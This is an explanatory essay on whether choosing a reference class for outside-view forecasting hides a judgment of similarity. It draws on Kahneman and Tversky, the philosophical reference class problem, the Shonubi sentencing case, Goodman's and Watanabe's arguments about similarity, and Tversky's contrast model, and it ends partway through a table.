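# Is Choosing a Reference Class a Hidden Judgment of Similarity?

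## What is the outside view, and what is the objection to it?

A forecaster who takes the outside view sets aside the details of the present case and starts from how a set of past cases turned out. That set, which the forecaster treats as similar to the present case, is the *reference class*. The *base rate* of an outcome is the share of the class in which it occurred. If 30 of 100 comparable restaurants closed within a year, the base rate of closure is 30 percent. A forecaster who takes the *inside view* works instead from the plan, people, obstacles and inner workings of the present case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew the distinction in the 1970s, and planners, government departments and competitive forecasters have since taken it up.

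Much of the outside view's appeal is that counting past outcomes looks more objective than arguing about the case at hand. The objection is that someone first has to decide which past cases to count.

### The curriculum project

The distinction came out of one of Kahneman's own failures, which he describes in *Daniel Kahneman: Beware the 'inside view'*, an excerpt from his 2011 book. In the 1970s he persuaded officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a curriculum in judgment and decision making, and he put together a team to write the textbook. It included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education and an expert in curriculum development. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters and taught a few trial lessons. Kahneman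 asked everyone to write down, without discussion, how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the Ministry. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

Kahneman then asked Fox whether he could think of other teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch, and how much longer they had needed from the point this team had reached. Fox said that about 40 percent never finished. He could think of none that finished in less than seven years or took more than ten. Kahneman asked how the present team compared in skills and resources, and Fox said it was slightly below average.

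The team carried on anyway. The book took eight more years. By then Kahneman had left the team and the country, and the Ministry had lost its enthusiasm, so no one ever used the text.

Fox had written down roughly two years, like everybody else, minutes before he recalled the other teams. In a later lecture, *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, Kahneman (2007) treated this as the real puzzle: Fox already had all the information he needed to see that his estimate was ridiculous, but he had not connected it to the estimate. To see your own project as one point in a distribution, you have to forget things you know about it, and people resist that.

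Forgetting the details of a project can help because a record of how long past projects took already includes the effects of setbacks, whether or not anyone foresaw them. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), which set out the original procedure, gives the example of a building that can be finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, no strikes and no unusual weather. Each setback is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. (With ten independent setbacks at 10 percent each, it is about 65 percent.) People who plan from the inside tend to miss this because they consider the setbacks one at a time or never think of them at all.

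The story itself is weak evidence for the method. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast here "surely a fluke" and admits that Fox's survey, done from memory on a Friday afternoon, did not meet scientific standards. He defends the outside view on general grounds, saying it will show roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen".

### The three steps

In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006) describes a formal version of the outside view called *reference class forecasting*. The UK Department for Transport and the Treasury decided in 2004 to use it in appraising large transport projects. The method has three steps.

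1. Choose a reference class of past, similar projects. It must be broad enough for the statistics to mean something and narrow enough to be "truly comparable" with the project at hand.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class: how many projects failed, how long the others took, how far they ran over budget.
3. Place the present project in that distribution.

In the curriculum story, the reference class was teams at a comparable stage that had tried to build a curriculum from nothing. In that class, 40 percent failed and the rest took seven to ten years to finish. Fox placed the team slightly below average, which implied a forecast slightly worse than the figures for the class.

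Using a reference class differs from arguing from a *single precedent*, which means drawing a conclusion about the present case from one past case. Suppose a publisher wants to know how many copies a new crime novel will sell. One editor says it is very like a crime novel the firm brought out three years ago, which sold 12,000 copies, so this one should sell about 12,000. She is arguing from a single precedent, and her inference is an *analogy* because she reasons from features the two books share, such as setting and style, to similar sales. Her colleague looks up every crime novel the firm has published in ten years and finds that they sold 4,000 copies on average. He is using a broad reference class. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for a public inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric project, gives the usual minimum for a reference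 class as 20 to 30 past projects, and preferably more.

The two editors' figures can also be combined, and this is where the details of the present case return. Kahneman and Tversky work through an example with the same numbers, in which an expert's intuitive estimate for a book is 12,000 copies and the class average is 4,000. How far the expert should retreat toward the average depends on how predictable sales are. Suppose that, shown two manuscripts, the expert could say which would sell more 80 percent of the time. Kahneman and Tversky turn this into a rough index of predictability, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and keep that fraction of the distance between the average and the estimate:

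4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

If sales were wholly unpredictable, the forecast would be 4,000 whatever the expert thought of the manuscript, and if they were perfectly predictable, it would be 12,000. Once the inputs are known, the calculation is mechanical. But the 4,000 is an average over some class of books, and the formula doesn't determine which class to use.

### Where likeness comes in

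*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) gave the outside view its standard description. The forecaster looks at how a group of other cases turned out, and these are "chosen to be similar in relevant respects" to the case in hand. Any two projects are similar in some respects, so only the word "relevant" narrows the class. A respect is relevant only if it has some bearing on the outcome, and someone has to judge that before there are any statistics to consult.

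The outside view is also usually described as ignoring the details of the project at hand. Flyvbjerg, retelling the curriculum story, says it ignored them completely. That is true of the second step but can't be quite true of the first, since nobody can find similar projects without knowing something about this one. Kahneman's question to Fox shows how many details can enter unnoticed. He asked about teams that were writing a curriculum, where none had existed before, at the stage his own team had reached. Each of those conditions picks out a detail of the project and treats it as relevant. He chose them rather than, say, the same country, the same subject or leadership by university professors. The choice looks sensible, and Fox evidently had no trouble with it.

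In a 2003 guide for executives, quoted at length in the online textbook chapter *The outside view*, Dan Lovallo and Kahneman acknowledge that choosing a reference class involves "both art and science" and usually means weighing similarities and differences on many variables. This may be easy for a new film, which can be compared with recent films in the same genre that had similar actors and budgets. It is harder for a chemical company considering an olefin plant (olefins are a raw material for plastics) that would use a new processing technology. The manager will instinctively look at olefin plants now in operation, but other chemical plants that were the first to use some new process may be a better guide, because the newness of the technology may affect the result more than the product does. Both sets of plants resemble the proposed one, so choosing between them requires a belief about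 what makes plants succeed or fail, and the outside view was supposed to work without that kind of belief.

Even for the film, choosing a class is harder than that guide suggests. In *Daniel Kahneman — Dyads, And Other Mysteries* (2023), the interviewer Joseph Walker asked how one should define the correct class. Kahneman replied that it had been pretty obvious for the curriculum, but that for a film one might use the director's earlier films or other films of the same genre, and "there isn't a single answer". He recommended trying more than one class and thinking harder if they disagree. So the method's inventors themselves described the judgment in the first step from the start. They and the critics disagree about how much it matters.

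### The objection as an argument

The objection is to Flyvbjerg's claim that the outside view "bypasses cognitive and political biases" and goes directly to outcomes. He reasons that forecasters who use it do not have to write scenarios, imagine events or gauge their own abilities, and so cannot get those things wrong. This seems right about those tasks, but he leaves choosing the reference class off his list of things a forecaster might get wrong, although he grants a little later that the choice becomes difficult with new and unfamiliar technologies.

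Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. To put a past case in a reference class, the forecaster must judge that it is like the present case.
2. To judge that two cases are alike, she must choose which features count and how much each of them counts.
3. Choosing which features count, and how much, is what a person does who argues from an analogy.
4. So the outside view has no special neutrality. It depends on the forecaster's own judgment in the same place as an argument from a single precedent does.

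Using a ready-made category, such as "all railway projects" in a database, still depends on judgments of similarity, made by whoever drew up the categories and by the forecaster who chose that one. Consider a planner who has to estimate the cost of a guided busway, a concrete track along which buses steer themselves. In Flyvbjerg's figures, rail projects cost on average 44.7 percent more than forecast and road projects 20.4 percent more. An estimate of 100 million would therefore rise to about 145 million if the busway belongs with the railways and about 120 million if it belongs with the roads, and the planner can't tell from the figures which class is right.

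The claim about features can be made more exact using a *similarity measure*, a rule that gives a number for how alike two cases are. The rule fixes which features to compare and how much weight each gets. A measure that gives most of its weight to the fixed track will put the busway near the railways, and one that gives most of it to the vehicles will put it near the roads. Forecasters seldom write down a measure, but the objector says that they act as if they had one, and that quoting a base rate to one decimal place can hide it. If the measure comes from the forecaster's picture of how busways work, then the outside view rests on an inside view, and perhaps there is no purely outside view at any level.

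The weakest part of the argument is the move from the third step to the conclusion. Even if the person who builds a class and the person who cites a precedent both choose features, it does not follow that the choice plays the same role in both arguments or weakens them equally. How serious this gap is depends on which of three quite different claims the objection is meant to establish.

The mildest version of the objection is that anyone who takes the outside view makes a judgment of similarity. A stronger version is that forecasting from a reference class is the same kind of inference as arguing from a single precedent, but with more cases. The strongest is that neither deserves more trust, so a person who cites a base rate has no advantage over one who cites a striking example.

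The mildest version of the objection does not establish the strongest. The busway planner cannot avoid a judgment of similarity, and that judgment changes her forecast. Yet whichever class she picks, she learns that 100 million is probably too low, which she would not have learned from the engineers' estimate alone. She would be in a much worse position if one plausible class pointed to a large overrun and another to a large saving. How far to trust the forecast therefore depends on how much the plausible classes disagree and on how well such forecasts have done before, and neither can be inferred from the mere fact that she made a judgment.

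Two methods can be of the same kind without being equally trustworthy. Asking one neighbour how she will vote and polling a thousand people are both ways of sampling voters, and the pollster has to judge whom to count as a likely voter. No one concludes from this that the neighbour is as good a guide as the poll. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, take nearly this position about forecasting. They describe the outside view as "forming a reference class of analogies", which concedes that it also relies on analogy, and they report that it performed better in private-equity investment decisions than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker.

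The separation also means that a good track record can't refute the objection. Such a record, whether from investment decisions or from the planning experiments, counts against the claim that the two deserve equal trust, but it doesn't show that the forecasters managed without judging which things were similar. In 1977 there was no such record to appeal to. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that their procedures had not yet been systematically evaluated, and offered them as suggestions for better practice.

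## Why does one case belong to many reference classes?

The planner could group the guided busway with railways or with roads, and the two classes have quite different cost records. Philosophers had described this problem more than a century before Kahneman and Tversky wrote. They call it the *reference class problem*. One case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing in the case determines which to use.

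*The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) traces the problem to the English logician John Venn, writing in 1866. Venn asked how likely John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis), is to live to sixty-one. Each of Smith's many properties puts him in a class. He is a man, an Englishman, a fifty-year-old, a consumptive and a person called Smith. The survival rate may differ from class to class, and accuracy can't decide which class to use because every one of them describes him correctly.

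The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the standard statement of the problem in 1949, when he wrote that a single thing or event "may be incorporated in many reference classes, from which different probabilities will ...". This was awkward for Reichenbach in particular because he held that a probability is a long-run frequency in a class. On that view, Smith's survival has no probability until someone assigns him to a class.

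### Two rates and no third

Suppose that 80 percent of Englishmen aged fifty live another eleven years, and that 30 percent of consumptives do. (Both rates are invented.) Nobody has kept separate records of consumptive Englishmen aged fifty.

The survival rate for men like Smith need not fall between the two known rates of 30 and 80 percent. Suppose the records cover 100,000 Englishmen of fifty, of whom 80,000 survived, and 50,000 consumptives, of whom 15,000 survived, and that 1,000 men appear in both sets. If all 1,000 died, then 80,000 of the other 99,000 Englishmen and 15,000 of the other 49,000 consumptives survived. If all 1,000 lived, then the survivors among the others were 79,000 Englishmen and 14,000 consumptives. Both cases fit the known rates, so the rate for men like Smith could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

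A forecaster can fill the gap with an assumption. Averaging the two rates gives 55 percent, but it is hard to justify averaging them. A more defensible assumption is that having consumption changes the odds of survival by the same factor for Englishmen of fifty as for people in general. The odds are 4 to 1 for the Englishmen and 3 to 7 for the consumptives. If 75 percent of people in general survive eleven years, their odds are 3 to 1, so consumption divides the odds by seven. Smith's odds are then 4 to 7, or about 36 percent. But if only 60 percent of people in general survive, the same calculation gives him about 53 percent. The forecaster therefore has to decide who counts as "people in general", which means choosing a reference class again, this time a larger one. The constant factor is also an assumption about how the disease affects middle-aged men, and neither rate is evidence for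 it.

Doctors often face this problem. In Devanesan's example, a patient belongs to a population in which 3 percent have a heart attack within ten years, but she may also be a diabetic, a smoker or an athlete. Or she may take two drugs whose separate effects her doctor knows. Together, their effects might add up, cancel out or harm her. Devanesan concludes that without some estimate of how the drugs interact, the doctor can't rationally adopt any degree of belief. That seems too strong for a doctor who has to prescribe something that day, and Devanesan concedes that people often form reasonably accurate beliefs about single cases from several sources. But the doctor can't work out how well the drugs work together from their separate success rates.

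### The narrowest class

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This uses as much as possible of what one knows about Smith while still having enough data. If a hospital had followed 2,000 consumptive Englishmen of fifty, an insurer would be foolish to keep using the rate for Englishmen in general. Flyvbjerg gives planners nearly the same rule when he tells them to make the class broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for comparison.

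In a 2007 article, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the rule is much less definite than it looks, partly because "reliable" is vague. Suppose the hospital had followed only 20 such men, of whom 8 survived. The observed rate is 40 percent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. With 200 patients and 80 survivors, the range shrinks to roughly 33 to 47 percent. Reichenbach's rule does not specify how many patients are needed for the statistics to be reliable, and it is hard to see how it could, since an insurer pricing one policy can tolerate more error than one pricing a million.

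"Narrowest" causes more trouble. One class is plainly narrower than another when it lies wholly inside it, as consumptive Englishmen lie inside Englishmen. Englishmen of fifty and consumptives overlap, so neither is narrower in that sense. Counting members doesn't help, because the counts can change when Smith doesn't. The invented records contain fewer consumptives than Englishmen of fifty, but if an epidemic tripled the number of consumptives, a forecaster who chose the smaller class would have to switch Smith to the other one.

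So the rule does not always select a single class. If there are good records for each of the two classes, but not for any narrower class within either that includes Smith, the rule yields both 80 percent and 30 percent. Reichenbach accepted this, and held that such cases have no formal solution and that the only course is to gather more information about the overlap. This is good advice for a medical researcher, but it is less useful to an insurer who must decide about Smith now.

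The new records would not settle the choice of class, because Smith has other properties. He may be a miner, or have a father who lived to ninety. Each added property makes the class smaller, until it contains only John Smith. The survival rate in that class is either 0 or 100 percent, and nobody will know which for eleven years, so someone has to stop adding properties before then. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested stopping at a "homogeneous" class, one that no relevant property divides any further, but this requires knowing which properties are relevant.

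The problem may remain even when the available classes agree. Hu (2024) gives a reason to think so in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, which discusses algorithmic risk scores. A score is *calibrated* within a group if, for example, 60 percent of the members it puts at 60 percent risk go on to have the outcome. Defenders of calibration often say that such scores mean the same thing for people in different groups. Hu replies that calibration cannot guarantee this, because people belong to many groups.

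In an invented example, a score gives 100 people a 60 percent risk of reoffending. The group has 25 each of younger men, older men, younger women and older women. Of these, 20 younger men, 10 older men, 10 younger women and 20 older women reoffend. The rate is 60 percent among men, women, younger people and older people, but it is 80 percent among younger men and older women, and 40 percent among older men and younger women. A forecaster who checked all four broad classes would find the same rate in each, but a 60 percent forecast would be 20 points off the rate in each person's age-and-sex group.

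### Beyond frequencies

Hájek's main argument is that other theories of probability share this problem with Reichenbach's, except those that give almost no guidance about which probabilities to use. If he is right, defining probabilities as something other than frequencies isn't enough to stop them from depending on classes.

On the *classical* theory, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges of up to one metre, and we know nothing else about it. What is the probability that the next cube has an edge of at most half a metre? If equal ranges of edge length are equally possible, it is 1/2. But a cube with a half-metre edge has faces of a quarter of a square metre, so if equal ranges of face area are equally possible, it is 1/4. If equal ranges of volume are equally possible, it is 1/8. The probability depends on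 how one classifies the event, though this is a reference class problem only in a loose sense, because nobody is choosing among populations of cubes.

The *logical* theory takes a probability to be the degree to which some evidence supports a hypothesis. "Smith is English and fifty" supports his survival to one degree and "Smith is consumptive" to another, so we have to choose the evidence instead of the class. The *propensity* theory takes a probability to be the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. When a machine tosses a fair coin, the same toss is an instance of more than one set-up. The set-up "a toss of a fair coin" has a tendency of one half to give heads, while "a toss by this machine, at this spring setting, with heads up at the start" may have a tendency close to one.

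Most forecasters would say that their probabilities are degrees of belief, so the *subjective* theory matters most here. Devanesan sets out Hájek's dilemma for it. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti required only that a person's degrees of belief be coherent. Someone may then be 99 percent sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, whatever the evidence, provided she is 1 percent sure that it won't. De Finetti escapes the reference class problem only because his theory doesn't require beliefs to fit any facts about how often things happen. If the theory adds that requirement, it has to specify which frequencies the beliefs should fit, so the problem returns. Devanesan uses this against the philosopher Jonathan Fuller's proposal to treat a patient's risk as the doctor's degree of belief, informed by clinical judgment. Devanesan objects that the doctor still needs to know which evidence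 should constrain that belief.

Hájek then splits the problem in two. The *metaphysical* problem is about what Smith's probability of survival really is, given that he belongs to classes with different rates. Hájek thinks this rests on a mistake about what kind of thing a probability is. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define conditional ones from them:

P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

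Hájek starts with conditional probability. A probability is always the probability of one thing given another, much as a distance is always from one place to another. Smith's probability of survival is 80 percent given that he is a fifty-year-old Englishman and 30 percent given that he has tuberculosis. Both statements are true and they don't conflict, and Smith has no further "real" probability of survival.

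The *epistemological* problem is which of these numbers to act on, and Hájek concedes that it remains. Devanesan points out that nobody has a frequency for the class defined by everything known about a person, which is a problem for the obvious answer of conditioning on everything one knows about Smith. Hájek's solution may well be right, but it solves the half of the problem that gives a forecaster less trouble, since the insurer could price Smith's policy without knowing his real probability.

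### How much heroin?

The choice of reference class affected the length of Charles Shonubi's prison sentence. Customs officers stopped him at Kennedy Airport in New York in December 1991, after a flight from Lagos. Over two days he passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin, and a jury convicted him of importing it. Under the federal sentencing rules at the time, his sentence depended on the total quantity he had smuggled, including on trips he had not been charged for. His passport and his absences from work pointed to eight trips to Nigeria in fifteen months. He earned $12,000 a year as a toll collector, and the tickets cost at least $900 each. The courts inferred that he had carried heroin every time, but no one knew how much he had carried on the first seven trips.

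The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, began by multiplying the 427.4 grams from the one trip he knew about by eight, the total number of trips. The result, 3,419.2 grams, was above the 3,000-gram threshold for a much higher range of sentences, and he imposed 151 months. In forecasting terms, he had argued from a single precedent by assuming that the other seven trips were like the known one. On appeal, Judge Cardamone (1993) rejected this estimate in *United States v. Shonubi*. He accepted the eight smuggling trips but called the quantity "surmise and conjecture", and required "specific evidence" such as drug records, admissions or live testimony.

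So the government found a reference class. According to *United States v. Shonubi* (Weinstein, 1995), its statistician, David Boyum, obtained customs data on 117 Nigerians caught at Kennedy Airport with swallowed heroin between the dates of Shonubi's first and last trips. They had carried 432.1 grams on average, within five grams of Shonubi's last load. The class also showed how much the loads varied, which the single precedent could not. Boyum had a computer pick seven of the 117 loads at random and add them up, 100,000 times. He concluded that it was "99 percent probable" that Shonubi had imported more than 2,090.2 grams.

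The defence argued that smugglers probably carry more as they gain experience, so early trips should count for less. It also argued that customs officers are more likely to catch people with large loads, which would make the average too high. This second argument also challenges the choice of reference class, because all 117 couriers had been caught, while Shonubi had got through on his seven earlier trips. Those trips belong to the class of undetected trips, for which there were no records.

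A court-appointed panel of experts took seriously the idea that Shonubi had learned to carry larger loads. One of them, David Schum, filled 103 balloons with a pound of powdered sugar and thought about swallowing them. He then assumed that Shonubi had started with the smallest load any of the 117 had carried and worked up to 427.4 grams. Weinstein made his own estimate by multiplying a low guess at each load by the probability that Shonubi had carried heroin on that trip. Newman's (1997) judgment in *United States v. Shonubi* records these rival figures.

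| Basis of the estimate | Total for eight trips |
|---|---|
| Shonubi's last load, times eight | 3,419 g |
| Average of the 117 couriers for seven trips, plus his last load | about 3,452 g |
| Loads rising in equal steps from the smallest of the 117 | 1,930 g |
| The same, with slower learning | 1,479 g |
| Weinstein's own low estimates | 2,110 g |

(The second figure follows from Boyum's average; the government didn't try to prove that much.) The last three estimates differ by more than 600 grams, but all lie between one and three kilograms, and the sentencing rules treated all amounts in that range alike. Weinstein settled on that range. With an increase for Shonubi's perjury, the sentence was again 151 months.

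In 2001 Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson treated the Shonubi case as an instance of the reference class problem. Shonubi was a Nigerian who had swallowed heroin and landed at Kennedy Airport within a particular fifteen-month period. He was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, a student of architecture and a resident of New Jersey. The average toll collector presumably imports no heroin, but nobody would use toll collectors to estimate the amounts he carried, because we believe a person's job has little to do with how much heroin he can swallow once he has decided to smuggle it. That belief comes from outside the list of classes he belongs to.

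Other classes are harder to dismiss. Shonubi told an agent that he owned the heroin, and Weinstein believed him. People who own their loads may carry more than people who carry for someone else, or they may be more careful. Boyum's class included both groups. It also left out couriers of other nationalities, though it isn't obvious that nationality affects the size of a load more than ownership does.

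The appeals court rejected the second estimate too. Newman granted that the records of the 117 couriers "arguably provided some basis for an estimate", but they showed what other people had done, and the court wanted evidence of what Shonubi had done. Weinstein had pointed out that even the 427.4 grams was an extrapolation, because a chemist had tested just four balloons and multiplied. Newman answered that those four came from Shonubi's own load and that his lawyers had not objected to the method. The defence's statistician, Michael Finkelstein, had drawn a more useful distinction, which was that the chemist picked the four balloons at random from the whole load, but nobody had picked the eighth trip at random from the eight. Newman added that this distinction applies especially to an estimate based on the 117 couriers.

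Shonubi's final sentence was 97 months, four and a half years less than before, according to the last ruling in *United States v. Shonubi*. The appeals court decided that evidence about other people, whatever class they belonged to, was not enough to add to a man's punishment. This is a rule about fairness and would hold even if the estimate had been excellent. The court did not decide that Boyum had chosen the wrong class or that some other class was right.

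### Judgment in the model

Allen and Pardo (2007), in *The Problematic Value of Mathematical Models of Evidence*, examined attempts to calculate the value of particular pieces of legal evidence, including carpet fibres and DNA matches, and concluded that such models explain much less about that value than their builders assume. For example, if a fibre on a victim's coat matches the carpet in a suspect's flat, how strongly the match counts as evidence depends on how rare the carpet is. The carpet may be rare in the country, common in the town and standard in the suspect's building.

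*The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007), a reply published the same year, concedes that reference class problems are everywhere but denies that they rule out formal analysis. A witness or a judge can choose a class by judgment and then calculate. According to the reply, the people who build formal models never assumed that each piece of evidence has one correct class that they could find without judgment.

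The reply seems right that a calculation can be useful even though someone had to choose its inputs. An expert who testifies that one carpet in 500 would match gives the jury useful information, as long as she says which carpets she counted. But the result is only as good as the choice of inputs. The legal scholar Edward Cheng later proposed choosing the reference class statistically, by treating rival classes as rival models of the same data.

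Both sides of that exchange accept that the facts of a case do not determine which reference class to use. The facts settle only which classes Smith and Shonubi belong to, and there are a great many, so the choice among them needs some other basis. This gives the objector part of her case against the outside view, but not the first step of her argument, that the forecaster chooses by judging which past cases are *like* the present one. Under Reichenbach's rule, the choice depends partly on where good records exist. Boyum used the couriers for whom the customs service had figures, and the appeals court excluded his class because the couriers were other people, however much they resembled Shonubi. Perhaps a judgment of similarity lies behind all these choices, but the reference class problem alone does not prove it.

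## Can similarity be judged without deciding what matters?

The second step of the objection is that nobody can judge two cases to be alike without choosing which features count and how much. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" that counting shared features can't replace that choice. The essay appeared in 1972 and later in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (Goodman, 2020). On his argument, the busway planner couldn't avoid the choice by listing everything that is true of the busway, of railways and of roads, and seeing which pair has the most in common.

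### Too many likenesses

Goodman considers several definitions of "similar". If sharing one property is enough, then everything is similar to everything else. A busway and a teaspoon, for example, both weigh more than a gram, and neither is a prime number. But no two things are similar if they must share all their properties. Goodman argues that counting shared properties can't show which pairs are more alike either, because every pair shares the same number, a claim that sounds absurd but has a short proof.

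Naming the respect in which two things are alike replaces the claim of similarity with a statement of what they share. "A busway is like a railway in having a fixed track" means only that both have a fixed track, so the word "like" is no longer needed. Goodman contrasts this with motion. "It is moving" is incomplete until someone says relative to what, but we still need the word "moving" afterwards.

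The remaining option is to count only important properties, or to give them more weight. Goodman agrees that people do this, but he thinks importance depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about where they are going and whose they are. In another of his examples, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but to someone who is thirsty, the first and third are more alike because both are water.

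One of the seven strictures is about prediction. Philosophers have long worried about whether the future will resemble the past. Goodman says he is certain that it will, in some way or other, and that the difficulty is to say in which way. Suppose three successive extensions of a metro line cost 1, 2 and 3 billion. A straight line through these figures gives 4 billion for the fourth. But the formula

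cost = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3),

where x is the number of the extension, also fits all three and gives 10 billion for the fourth. Each forecast continues a pattern in the record. Multiplying the product of the three brackets by a suitable number gives any fourth cost one likes, and the first three still fit.

### The ugly duckling

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved the result about counting. Blumson explains in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* that Watanabe named it after Hans Christian Andersen's "The Ugly Duckling" because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

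Suppose two ducklings are yellow and a cygnet is grey. The first duckling hatched on Monday, and the other two birds hatched on Tuesday. If we treat a property as the class of birds that have it, two descriptions that pick out the same birds count as one property. Each bird is either in a class or out of it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible classes. Colour and hatching day are enough to describe every class.

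| Birds in the class | A property that picks them out |
|---|---|
| None | yellow and grey all over |
| First duckling | hatched on Monday |
| Second duckling | yellow and hatched on Tuesday |
| Cygnet | grey |
| Both ducklings | yellow |
| First duckling and cygnet | grey or hatched on Monday |
| Second duckling and cygnet | hatched on Tuesday |
| All three | yellow or grey |

The two ducklings share exactly two classes, "yellow" and "yellow or grey". The first duckling and the cygnet also share two, "grey or hatched on Monday" and "yellow or grey". The second duckling and the cygnet share two as well. By this count, no pair of birds is more alike than any other.

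The proof for larger numbers is the same. With n objects there are 2ⁿ classes. A class that contains two particular objects can include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² such classes, whichever two objects we choose. Among ten objects, every pair shares 256 of the 1,024 classes. Proportions don't distinguish the pairs either. Another 2ⁿ⁻² classes contain only the first object of the pair, and 2ⁿ⁻² contain only the second, so every pair shares a third of the classes that contain at least one of them.

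Blumson finds that the result holds under several ways of admitting fewer properties, so it isn't enough to reply, as most people will want to, that "grey or hatched on Monday" isn't a real property. If we admit only properties that something actually has, we lose "yellow and grey all over", which no pair shared anyway. If we admit only complete descriptions, such as "yellow and hatched on Monday", no two birds share any, and all pairs tie at zero. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong accepted properties joined by "and", provided something has both, but rejected those formed with "or" or "not". But "yellow" is equivalent to "yellow, or yellow and hatched on Monday", which joins two properties with "or". Blumson shows that on Armstrong's rules, taken strictly, each thing has only one property and shares it with nothing that differs from it.

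Blumson's own solution is to give the properties different weights. Suppose "yellow" has a weight of 3, "hatched on Tuesday" has a weight of 1 and every other property has none. The two ducklings then have a similarity score of 3, the second duckling and the cygnet have a score of 1, and the first duckling and the cygnet have a score of 0. If we swap the two weights, the second duckling is more like the cygnet than like the other duckling.

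Leaving a property out of a comparison amounts to giving it a weight of zero. A planner who compares projects on the twelve columns of a database will find that some pairs match on more columns than others, but only because all properties without a column are left out.

The theorem strongly supports the second step of the objection, because it shows that some pairs of things can be more similar than others only if some properties have more weight than others. But it doesn't imply that all weights are equally good, and philosophers disagree about what the weights depend on. Goodman thought they depended on people's interests. David Lewis, another American philosopher, thought that some properties are more natural than others, whatever anyone cares about. If Lewis was right, a forecaster who weights the wrong properties has made a mistake about the world.

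### A formula for likeness

Amos Tversky, Kahneman's collaborator, put weights at the centre of a theory of how people judge similarity. Most psychologists had treated things as points in a space, with similar things close together. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, described each thing by a set of features and proposed what he called the *contrast model*:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

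S(a, b) is how similar a is to b. A and B are their sets of features, so A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how much a set of features stands out (its salience). The nonnegative weights θ, α and β set how much the shared features count in favour of similarity and how much the features unique to a and to b count against it.

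The formula is a similarity measure, and it can be applied to the busway. Suppose the busway has a track and buses, a railway has a track and trains, and a road has buses and cars. Let the track have a salience of 4 and the other features 2 each, with θ = 1 and α = β = ½. (All these numbers are invented.)

- Busway and railway: 4 − ½ × 2 − ½ × 2 = 2
- Busway and road: 2 − ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = −1

The busway is more like a railway. If the buses are instead given a salience of 4 and the track 2, the two scores swap and the busway is more like a road, although the busway itself hasn't changed.

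Tversky meant the model to describe how people judge similarity, so a planner can't use it to decide how salient the track should be. He also acknowledged that the model starts from a short list of features that people have already selected as relevant from everything they know. *On the similarity of features* objects that people identify features by judging similarity in the first place. This seems right about the busway, since anyone who lists "track" among its features has already judged a concrete channel for buses to be enough like a pair of rails to be called by the same word.

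### Germany, China and Austria

Tversky's experiments, mostly with Israeli students, showed how easily the weights change. In one, he put together 20 sets, each containing a well-known pair of countries and a less familiar pair. He asked 30 students which pair in each set was more similar, and another 30 which was more different. In the first group, 67 percent said West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were. In the second group, 70 percent said the two Germanys were more different. If similarity and difference were opposites, the two percentages would add to 100. Over all 20 sets, their sum averaged 113.5.

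Tversky's explanation was that people attend more to shared features when they judge similarity and more to distinctive ones when they judge difference. The students knew more features of both kinds for the two Germanys. Something similar may happen when people argue over a precedent. If one side asks how it resembles the present case and the other asks how it differs, each can find many features to cite in a well-known precedent.

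The direction of a comparison can matter too. Distance is the same both ways, so if similarity worked like distance, North Korea would be as similar to China as China is to North Korea. Tversky compiled 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other. When he asked 69 students which phrasing they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the reverse. He then had two groups of 77 students rate the similarity of all the pairs on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries reversed for the second group. On average, students gave higher ratings when asked how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one.

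The contrast model can explain this if people focus on the subject of the comparison, which makes α larger than β. Suppose the two countries' shared features have a salience of 10, China's own features 6 and North Korea's own 2, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. North Korea's similarity to China is then 10 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 7.2, but China's similarity to North Korea is only 10 − 4.8 − 0.4 = 4.8. Later experiments found lopsided ratings only under fairly narrow conditions, so the effect may be less general than Tversky believed. Where it occurs, it would favour famous precedents, since people usually ask how similar the new case is to the famous one.

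In the experiment that matters most for choosing a reference class, Tversky asked two groups of 35 students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Both groups' lists included Sweden and Hungary, but the third country differed.

| Third country on the list | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

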